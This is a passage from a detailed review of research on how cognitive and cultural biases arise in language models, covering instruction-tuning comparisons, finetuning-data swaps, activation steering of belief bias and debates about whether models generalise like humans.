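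So a model's default skew is not good evidence that pretraining taught it only about Western people. The skew could come from the mix of writers in the text, as in the example of city and rural voters, or from post-training that led the model to answer as one kind of speaker. A model's ability to imitate a group well is also not evidence that it thinks as the group does, or that it learned from the group's own words.

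In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja tested whether a model can answer as people who have written very little of the internet. They had Claude 3 Opus write cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Yanomami of the Amazon, partly from web searches. GPT-3.5 then acted as a member of each society in economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. Its choices differed between societies and qualitatively resembled those of real members in the societies for which data exist.

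But the paper acknowledges that the published results of the original experiments may have been in the models' training text, in which case the match could partly reflect memorization. The profiles also came largely from what outsiders have written about these societies, so a model that learned about the Hadza this way would be imitating a description of them. Simulating one representative per society can't show how much its members differ from each other.

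## Training experiments: where biases and skews enter

A finished model reflects its training text, network design, post-training and developer's rules, so a difference between two finished models could come from any of these. For example, *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, gives more collectivist answers than OpenAI's GPT-4, and attributes this to the text each model learned from. But the two companies also chose their own example answers, raters and rules, which could explain the difference too.

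Agreement between finished models is just as hard to interpret. Kraishan tested seven models from four training pipelines, and they shifted in the same directions. The models may have learned from similar text, or the test questions may cause the same shifts in any model. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

### Before and after instruction tuning

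The easiest comparison of this kind is between a base model and the same model after post-training. Cheung and colleagues used it to trace omission bias to chatbot training. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues used it to study belief bias and two decision-making biases.

One of these is the certainty effect. People offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000 tend to take the $4,000 gamble. When both chances are quadrupled, to 80% and 100%, most people switch to the certain $3,000, although the gamble still pays more on average ($3,200). The other is the decoy effect, in which adding a third option that nobody should want changes which of the first two people choose.

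The score is how often the model chooses a target option when the bias should appear, minus how often it chooses that option in a neutral version. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer and the neutral version uses invented words, so the score measures how much accuracy rises when belief and logic agree.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
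|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The base models scored close to zero, and all these scores rose with post-training. Results for the decoy effect were mixed. The cleanest comparisons are between Google's T5 and Flan-T5 and between the two Mistral models, because instruction tuning is the only known difference within each pair. OpenAI has not published exactly how its three models differ.

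But these low scores may hide a bias, since davinci, for example, nearly always picked the last option in the decoy task. Itzhak and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the permitted answers for base models, whereas they used the written answers of tuned models.

Mistral's score depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers first showed the base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the instruction-tuned version. These examples taught it the format of a choice but nothing about gambles. The other base models' scores stayed low. But Lampinen and colleagues had found belief bias in all three of their base models, two of which were much larger than Mistral 7B. So instruction tuning may have created these biases, or it may have taught the models to answer well enough for existing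 biases to show.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from the example answers used in finetuning. If the examples create the biases, two different base models should end up with similar biases after learning from the same examples. If pretraining creates them, a base model should keep its pattern of biases whichever examples it learns from.

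The researchers used T5-11B and the open model OLMo-7B. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language-processing tasks, and OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. The researchers tuned each base model on each collection separately. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set things like the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models.

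To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters, as Centaur's team did, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. On a general-knowledge test, the tuned models still gained over 85% as much as the developers' own tuned versions. The researchers then scored each model on 32 biases. Thirty came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

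The random seed alone changed some scores substantially. Three OLMo models that differed only in their seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The researchers therefore averaged over seeds. These averages correlated with the scores of the developers' versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so they reproduce the original models only moderately well.

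The table shows the averages for five biases, picked to illustrate the different patterns.

| Bias | OLMo, tuned on Tulu-2 | OLMo, tuned on Flan | T5, tuned on Tulu-2 | T5, tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
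| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The scores for framing, belief bias and hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) depend on the base model and hardly at all on the instruction data. Loss aversion instead depends on the instruction data, with positive scores after training on Tulu-2 and slightly negative scores after Flan in both base models. Negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) also seems to depend on the instruction data, but its scores varied so much between seeds that this may be chance.

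To judge all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and asked which points lay close together. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It is 1 for tight groups that are far apart, and about 0 if the groups mean nothing.

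Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that chose its own two groups scored the same as grouping by base model. The researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

They also looked at six models that other teams had built by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The base model again mattered more than the instruction data, with a score of 0.096 against 0.014.

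### How much the grouping shows

A silhouette of 0.1 is weak. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer on average than models with different bases (a distance of 1.183 versus 1.327). Differences between seeds increase all the distances, which lowers the score even if the base model strongly determines some biases, as it apparently does for framing. The gap between the base-model and instruction-data scores also narrowed when the researchers compared the models on 6,000 individual scenarios instead of 32 averages. The scores were 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data, both higher than chance would explain.

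Statistical significance is also less reassuring than it looks, because the main experiment has only two base models. The three seeds of each combination are near-copies, so adding more seeds would not show how a third base model would behave. In the Llama and Mistral comparison, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Even if the division by base model were the best of the ten, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten.

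OLMo and T5 also differ in much more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger, and it learned to fill in gaps, while OLMo continues a text from left to right. The researchers also kept each base model's original tuning settings, so OLMo was trained for about 5,500 steps and T5 for 16,000. Any of these differences could make models with the same base alike. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more similar in size and design, so the smaller comparison between them is a useful check. But their developers have not released the pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell which differences in the text might matter.

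The researchers describe the source as a latent bias that pretraining leaves in the model and tuning brings out, but they did not observe it directly. Before tuning, both base models scored between −0.03 and 0.09 on the certainty effect and on belief bias.

The pattern also does not always look human. OLMo's negative belief score means that it judged valid arguments with believable conclusions less accurately than valid arguments about invented things. The version tuned by its developers scored −0.32 on valid arguments and 0.53 on invalid ones. A model that says "invalid" more often when an argument mentions real things would get similar scores, so they may be unrelated to whether the conclusion is believable.

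Above all, no version of the experiment changed how biased the human text was. People wrote most of the pretraining text for both models, and it must have contained many biased judgements and believable facts. Even if pretraining is the main source of the biases, they could still come from copying, convergence or the design of the network. The result does make it harder to blame all of the biases on the people who write example answers.

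### Countries and dialects

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of cultural skew. It compares nine models from the Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B families at different stages of training, from the base model to instruction tuning and then preference tuning. Preference tuning trains a model to favour answers that a person or another model ranked higher.

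They used 245 questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues that people in seven countries had answered, and the same kind of similarity measure. On a 100-point scale, the base version of Llama 2 was 0.3 points closer to Americans than to Jordanians, and the chat version was 4.5 points closer. The corresponding gap for Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base version was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The other models followed similar trends, but none moved much towards or away from Germany or Australia relative to the United States.

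These shifts are small, and the starting point may be misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their answers almost evenly. If that is true here, the base models' closeness to Nigerians might only mean that Nigerians were more divided on these questions. The later shift would then come partly from the model starting to favor particular answers, though those answers were still closer to American ones than to Jordanian or Chinese ones.

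The dialect test measured skill instead of opinion. In a recorded guessing game, one player gave hints about a secret word and another tried to guess it. The model had to supply the word after reading the conversation. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players, scoring around 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. One instruction-tuned version of Mistral gained 29.3 points on the American games, 20.3 on the Nigerian ones and 15.2 on the Indian ones. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed these results much less than instruction tuning did.

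Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind the chatbot Starling. A reward model scores answers during preference tuning, and this one was trained on rankings by GPT-4. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of 21 countries correlated at 0.93 with the ranking by Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll. On average, it preferred the United States to 99.4% of the other countries. Starling itself did not pick up these preferences, and its ranking of countries resembled those of the other Mistral models, including the base model. The researchers conclude that when preference tuning does not cover a question, the model keeps the preferences it had from pretraining.

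Studies that used models released by others could not change one thing at a time. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did their own training, though they measured opinions on topics rather than closeness to countries. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two sets of example answers and tested copies saved during training. Each copy answered 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed support, opposition or neutrality.

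The example answers in the training data quickly set the models' positions. After training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and was near its peak after 9% of the training. After training on Alpaca, which contains machine-written examples, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The training data leaned the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive. The models were largely copying these answers, which came from other models rather than from people.

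Preference tuning on two standard datasets usually changed little, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and rarely in opinion. The researchers then built 9,453 prompts with opposing pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, raised support on immigration by 53 points when the data favoured support, but only partly reversed the model's position when the data favoured opposition. Another method, which penalises any departure from the instruction-tuned model, changed almost nothing.

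If the same is true of commercial models, the liberal shift that Santurkar and colleagues found after post-training may come more from the example answers than from the raters.

The strong effect of example answers here is compatible with their weak effect on cognitive biases, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, so examples that shift both answers in the same way change the model's opinion without changing its bias. The base model can therefore determine how much wording matters, while the example answers determine what the model tends to say.

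### Changing what a model reads first

Researchers can also search the pretraining text of open models for the source of an answer. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naous and colleagues' finding that widely used text collections such as Wikipedia lean strongly towards the West. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined what the base model OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The more often a culture appeared in the pretraining text, the more the model could recall about it, and for some rare cultures it produced nothing specific. The model also tended to mention very common items whichever culture the prompt named.

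The link to training data is less clear for moral judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo-2-32B's training data for phrases from its answers and found few matches, mostly in the explanations rather than the final decisions. The paper takes this as evidence that the model was not directly reproducing training text. But a search for matching phrases would miss an attitude that many writers had expressed in different words.

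In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) pretrained a very small model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million arithmetic problems and nothing else. A typical example is 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, the kind of calculation a person would need to compare two gambles. The training data contained no sentences, so the model could not have copied any human judgement.

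In the main version, numbers appeared about as often as they do in everyday life. Probabilities were distributed like English expressions for chance, which cluster near 0 and 1, and amounts of money like debits from British bank accounts. Other versions used evenly spread numbers or scrambled the answers. The researchers then gave each trained model the options from real experiments, extracted its internal representations of them, and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from those representations. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each regression explained.

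| Source of the prediction | Gambles (about 13,000 problems) | Smaller payment now or larger one later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.0% | 10.8% |
| Realistic numbers, scrambled answers | 61.4% | 60.7% |
| Evenly spread numbers, correct answers | 69.3% | 64.0% |
| Realistic numbers, correct answers | 70.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, reading the problems as text | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Psychologists' standard model | 51.5% | 53.4% |

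The model trained only on arithmetic did slightly better than Llama 3, which was trained on a large part of the internet. Training on sums with correct answers mattered more than using realistic numbers. Realistic numbers added only 1.5 points over evenly spread ones for gambles, and did slightly worse than them in a separate set of choices about delayed payments (95.5% against 96.1%).

Realistic numbers did make a difference to the shape of what the model learned. Psychologists describe how people distort probabilities with the formula

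w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the true probability and w is its weight in a decision. The model's internal representation of probability fitted this curve with γ = 0.58, close to the 0.61 that psychologists have found for gains. At 0.58, a 5% chance counts like 14% and a 50% chance like 40%. The models trained on other versions of the sums showed fewer such distortions. A plausible reason is that a model which mostly practises on probabilities near 0 and 1 learns to tell those apart and blurs the ones in the middle. The match was looser for money. Losses weighed 1.4 times as much as gains in the model, compared with about 2.25 times in people.

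This is the most direct evidence for convergence, since the model developed human-like distortions from a task and from realistic frequencies. A large limitation is that the small model never chose anything. The regression learned from human data how to turn the model's internal numbers into choices, so the result shows only that those numbers contain useful information. A model's own choices may not reflect that information. Llama 3's internal numbers explained 66.2% of the variation in people's choices between gambles, but its stated choices explained only 14.2%. Zhu and colleagues also tested only choices with explicit numbers, so their results provide little evidence about belief bias or about a model that learned from text.

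### An experiment to separate copying from convergence

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky considered pretraining one model on different collections of text, but rejected this as too costly. For belief bias, the experiment might not need a large model. Researchers could write an artificial body of text about an invented world, so that they would decide which statements count as common knowledge. They could then independently vary whether the text contains biased judgements, such as characters praising bad arguments for conclusions they believe, and whether believable conclusions usually follow from their premises, as in the invented reader's world where 80% of believable arguments were valid.

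| | Believable conclusions are usually valid | Believability says nothing about validity |
|---|---|---|
| Text with biased judgements | Copying and convergence both predict belief bias | Only copying predicts it |
| Text without biased judgements | Only convergence predicts it | Neither predicts it |

With three seeds for each combination, this would take 12 small models, the same number as the swapped-data experiment. Each model would judge new arguments about the same invented world, and the signed content-effect score would show which combinations produced the bias. If the bias appeared even in the bottom right-hand corner, the cause would have to be something else, such as the network's design.

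The main risk is that small models won't learn to judge syllogisms at all. Every score would then be near zero, as with the base models above. The researchers would first have to show that the models beat chance on arguments where belief plays no role.

A similar experiment would work for cultural skew. Researchers could keep the topics and amount of pretraining text fixed, vary the share written by people in each country, and then give every model the same instruction tuning. If the models' default answers varied with the mix of writers, the pretraining text would explain the skew. If all the models gave answers close to those of Americans regardless of their pretraining text, the example answers used in instruction tuning would be the more likely cause.

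## Inside the model: how plausibility gets mixed with validity

Itzhak and colleagues varied how models were trained and measured the effect on their answers, but they did not observe the latent bias they think pretraining leaves behind. Another approach is to record a trained model's internal activity while it answers, then alter that activity and see how the answers change. This requires a model with public parameters. Much of the work so far concerns belief bias.

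### A concept as a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. Researchers call these numbers activations. We can treat each list as a position in space, just as two numbers give a position on a map.

To find a concept such as truth in a model's activations, researchers take the average activation for statements the model classifies as true and subtract the average for statements it classifies as false. The resulting direction points from "false" to "true".

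Take an invented model with only two activations. If the averages are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the truth direction is (2, 0). If they are (4, 5) for valid arguments and (1, 1) for invalid ones, the validity direction is (3, 4). Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b) = (2 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (2 × 5) = 0.6.

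Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always score close to 0, so 0.6 would be high.

In this invented model, an absurd conclusion that moves the activations 2 units towards "false" also moves them 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units towards "invalid". The model would then call a valid argument invalid if the premises had put it only 1 unit on the "valid" side of the borderline, but not if they had put it 3 units on that side. An overlap like this would produce belief bias, mostly on arguments near the borderline.

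Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answers by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations as it runs. If adding the truth direction makes the model call false statements true, the direction influences the answer rather than just correlating with it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it is still unclear exactly why such a simple method works.

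### The overlap in real models

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for this overlap in the ten models whose content effects they had measured. Each model judged the validity of arguments and, separately, the truth of statements drawn from a set of 1,056 conclusions. To find out what drives the models' verdicts, the researchers grouped the activations just before each answer by the verdict the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

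They then steered the model away from each of its original verdicts. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting the validity direction in the later layers flipped nearly every validity judgement, while doing so in the early layers flipped almost none. The truth direction had the same effect on judgements about truth.

In the layers where steering worked well, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions ranged from about 0.5 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. (The paper gives both 0.48 and 0.53 as the lower end.) The researchers compared this with two control directions, one separating harmful from harmless requests and the other separating broader from narrower terms, such as "dogs" and "labradors", using the same vocabulary as the syllogisms. The similarity to validity was 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. So the overlap does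 not arise just because both tasks have two possible answers or use the same words.

Adding the truth direction could also turn "invalid" answers into "valid", and adding the validity direction could turn "false" into "true". In nine of the ten models, this cross-task steering flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

"Valid" and "true" both express approval of what the model has read, so the shared part could be a general direction for approval. The two controls don't rule this out, since neither involves judging whether something is correct. A general approval direction would still explain belief bias, because a believable conclusion would push the model towards approving the argument. But the confusion would then extend well beyond logic and truth.

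Bertolazzi and colleagues next asked whether models with more similar directions are also more biased. They used three wordings of the task, with and without written-out reasoning, which gave 57 usable combinations of model and prompt. The best-fitting equation was

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for one-word answers only).

At a similarity of 0.6, the regression predicts a content effect of 0.26 for one-word answers and 0.07 with written-out reasoning. The link with similarity was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its size is uncertain. The estimated slope of 0.557 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.100 to 1.014, and the 57 data points come from only ten models in three families.

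Written-out reasoning reduced the content effect but did not make the two directions less similar, so their overlap can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning may instead move arguments further from the borderline, where the same effect from a false conclusion is too small to change the answer. When Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, the valid and invalid groups were further apart after reasoning, with fewer cases in between.

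### Tracing the steps in a small model

Directions don't show how a model works out an answer. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces the steps GPT-2 Medium takes, an early OpenAI base model with 345 million parameters. The researchers gave the model unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for the correct ending, C, and the tempting wrong one, B.

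To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers also ran it on a version of the argument made invalid by replacing the second B with another letter. They then copied activations piece by piece from the original run into the altered run and measured how much of the preference for C each copy restored.

Kim and colleagues found a sequence of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another, which they call a circuit. At first the model favours B, because the first premise continues "all A are" with B. Some heads then detect that B occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 lowers the score of the repeated letter. Later heads carry C to the end of the text. On arguments written with letters, removing the circuit damaged performance, while disabling every other head left performance intact.

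With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was enough by itself when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues infer that heads outside the circuit bring in knowledge from pretraining and contaminate the reasoning. This is odd evidence for contamination, because the circuit alone did worse than the whole model, so the other heads were helping on balance.

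A second test is more convincing. Whether the argument is about pilots or dentists should not affect the ending. When the researchers changed this first term in arguments with real words, the right ending's lead over the tempting one fell by an average of 0.66, about three times the original lead. With letters in place of words, the average drop was 0.00. The results varied a lot between arguments (±1.27).

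GPT-2 Medium was at least 60% accurate on only four of the 15 valid syllogism forms the researchers tested. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four and for a fifth, on which the model was 43% accurate. The researchers found similar circuits in Pythia and Llama models and a variant in Qwen. The table shows how often some of these models preferred the right ending.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
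|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Llama and Qwen did worse with false premises, as belief bias predicts, but the Pythia models did better. Llama also scored 19 points lower with words that agree with common knowledge than with letters. So real words can disrupt the circuit even when they don't contradict common knowledge.

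### Removing the bias by steering

If the overlap between truth and validity causes the bias, pushing the activations away from truth should reduce it. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation on the validity task, subtracted the average on the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. They chose the strength and the layer by trying many, which probably inflates the results a little.

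The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, going from 81.62% to 82.21%, but its mistakes no longer depended on how believable the arguments were. Qwen3-14B is reported to have improved from 86.54% to 96.70%, but 96.70% is also listed as its accuracy with written-out reasoning, so that figure may be a copying error.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 2,400 syllogisms to compute a steering direction, subtracting the model's average activations before wrong answers from its average before right ones. They tested it on another 2,400 syllogisms, varied the steering strength from −3 to 3, and reported the best value for each model. Their measure of the content effect is in points and resembles the Task 11 measure. The table shows seven of their eight models.

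| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

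For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no steering strength worked better than no steering. For Qwen 2.5 7B, steering removed all the bias that a test of this size could detect. According to a formula from *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, chance alone would give an unbiased model with 90% accuracy a content effect of about 1.4 on 2,400 problems.

Besides changing the effect of belief, steering along this direction shifted the models between answering "valid" and "invalid". Negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive strengths generally improved it on invalid ones. The content effect in the table, like the Task 11 measure, is also affected by a general preference for one answer. Before steering, Llama 3.2 1B's scores were close to those of a program that always answers "valid", although strong belief bias could produce similar scores. Some of the improvement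 may therefore come from correcting a general preference for one answer.

The researchers then let the sign depend on the argument. For each new argument, their program found the stored examples with the most similar activations, checked whether most of them were valid, and steered accordingly. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. But this method first classifies the argument and then pushes the model towards that verdict. The result does show that the activations contained better information about validity than the model's answers did, at least for someone with labelled examples for comparison.

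Steering for syllogisms had mixed effects on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

A later method targets content more directly. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to estimate what a model's activations would be if letters replaced the words in a syllogism, then shifted the real activations towards that estimate. They scored models by accuracy × (1 − belief bias), where belief bias is essentially the content effect that Bertolazzi and colleagues compute. In English, the average score over six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0.

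Although the small networks trained only on English, their average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six widely used languages, including French and Chinese. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, it rose only from 52.0 to 68.4. This is some evidence that the models represent logical form in a way that carries over between languages. However, the training also taught the networks to keep valid and invalid arguments apart, and the data contained only 24 logical forms, so the networks may have learned to recognise those forms and signal the answer.

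### Other biases

Evidence for an internal mechanism is weaker outside logic. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for activation directions behind four families of bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. One family includes anchoring and sunk-cost reasoning. At first, a simple classifier could tell biased from neutral prompts with over 99% accuracy, but only because the neutral prompts contained an extra instruction to think carefully. They then wrote matched prompts that encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and took the difference in activations between them.

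Subtracting these directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But random directions also reduced it, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. For judgement biases such as anchoring, steering also lowered Qwen's scores on unrelated tests by 19 points. These results look more like a general disturbance of the model than the removal of a particular bias. They also fit a caution from another paper. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not identify a unique internal representation. A random direction would have been a useful control in the syllogism studies too.

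Anchoring may also be spread across several parts of a model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that connections between components explained the effect more faithfully than individual components did.

### People and training data

None of these experiments measured how people reason. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite studies that link quick and slow thinking to different parts of the brain, but an overlap between directions in a network is not comparable with a map of brain areas. Kim and colleagues write that GPT-2's process of correcting its first guess differs from how human experts apply rules of logic, but the models seemed to share the errors of the Plymouth students, who were not experts. A model and a student could make the same mistake through the same kind of overlap or through different steps.

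Some evidence suggests that the circuit comes from pretraining. GPT-2 Medium is a base model, and Kim and colleagues found almost the same activation patterns in a copy trained further on argumentative texts. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that pretraining links truth and validity because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so a model learns to treat the two properties alike. This would be a form of convergence, but copying could produce the same overlap.

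The proposed experiment with invented worlds could test both explanations. Researchers would compute the truth and validity directions in each small model and see which kinds of training text make the two directions more similar.

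## Whether the resemblance shows that models generalise as humans do

Nobody set out to give language models belief bias, yet Lampinen and colleagues found it even on problems that no one had published before. This invites a larger conclusion. Perhaps a system that learns from people's writing also learns to extend its lessons to new cases as a person would, which would make its behaviour easier to predict. Written out in steps, the argument is:

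1. Models trained on human text show human patterns that nobody trained them to show.
2. These patterns appear on new problems, so the models have not simply memorised them.
3. Learning from human data therefore tends to produce human-like generalisation.
4. So models may also learn human values in a human-like way, and apply them in new situations roughly as people would.

Lampinen and colleagues support the claim about generalisation, with reservations. They call their results a "fairly general phenomenon of predictive models that learn from human-generated text", but make no claim about values. Writers who do make claims about values argue mostly from how training works and don't rely on the bias experiments. The complete argument therefore combines two lines of thought that developed separately.

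### The case that models will think like people

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope defends in detail the view that AI is human-like. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, had asked a podcast audience to imagine all possible minds as a giant sphere with every human in one tiny part of it. Pope replies that the minds developers could actually build occupy a much smaller region, because few learning methods work well and the successful ones resemble the brain's. Brains and models both mostly learn to predict their surroundings, then use a relatively small amount of reinforcement to direct behaviour. The engineers weren't trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the similarity as a sign that evolution and research found much the same solution. He adds that human text, which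 makes up most of the training data, brings models closer still.

As evidence, Pope cites experiments in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks into one working network, and another in which they trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers in a network of nearly 30 million. Both suggest that networks with similar training turn out alike. But they compare networks only with each other, so they don't show how similar any network is to a person. The bias experiments could help, because they compare models with people directly.

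Pope's description also fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits reasoning models, whose developers use much more reinforcement learning. In the gambling experiments by Ge and colleagues, reasoning models behaved less like people than conversational models did.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, similarly expects AI systems that don't have human goals or values to share our social and moral concepts and to think much as we do in many relevant ways, even if their internal structure is quite different. For this reason, Barnett would give them legal rights and some control of the future. This is a prediction, not an experimental finding.

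### Predicting a mistake and making one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict people need not resemble them, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. His example is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The writer can start with the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page from left to right gets the product first and has to work out the primes, which is far harder.

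Yudkowsky argues that someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors could play you on stage, making those errors at the right moments, without being as error-prone as you are. He concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as humans do, because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human.

The post does not discuss psychology experiments, but it suggests another explanation for belief bias. A model that accepts a bad argument about students and essays might be predicting that a typical writer would accept it. Testing the model on new problems doesn't rule this out, because the model could also predict how such a writer would respond to an unfamiliar problem.

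One commenter under the post pointed out that it shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title claims that the trained models are predictors. The commenter added that whether models think differently from us depends on how different the task is, not how difficult it is. A defender replied that the post was answering people who thought that training on human text would stop producing gains once models reached human ability. That seems right, but it leaves little support for the claim about how models think.

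A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post offers a third position, quoting the essay *Simulators* by the pseudonymous writer janus. On this view, a predictive model continues any text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it. The human-like errors would then belong to a character the model produces, and a different prompt could produce a character who reasons well.

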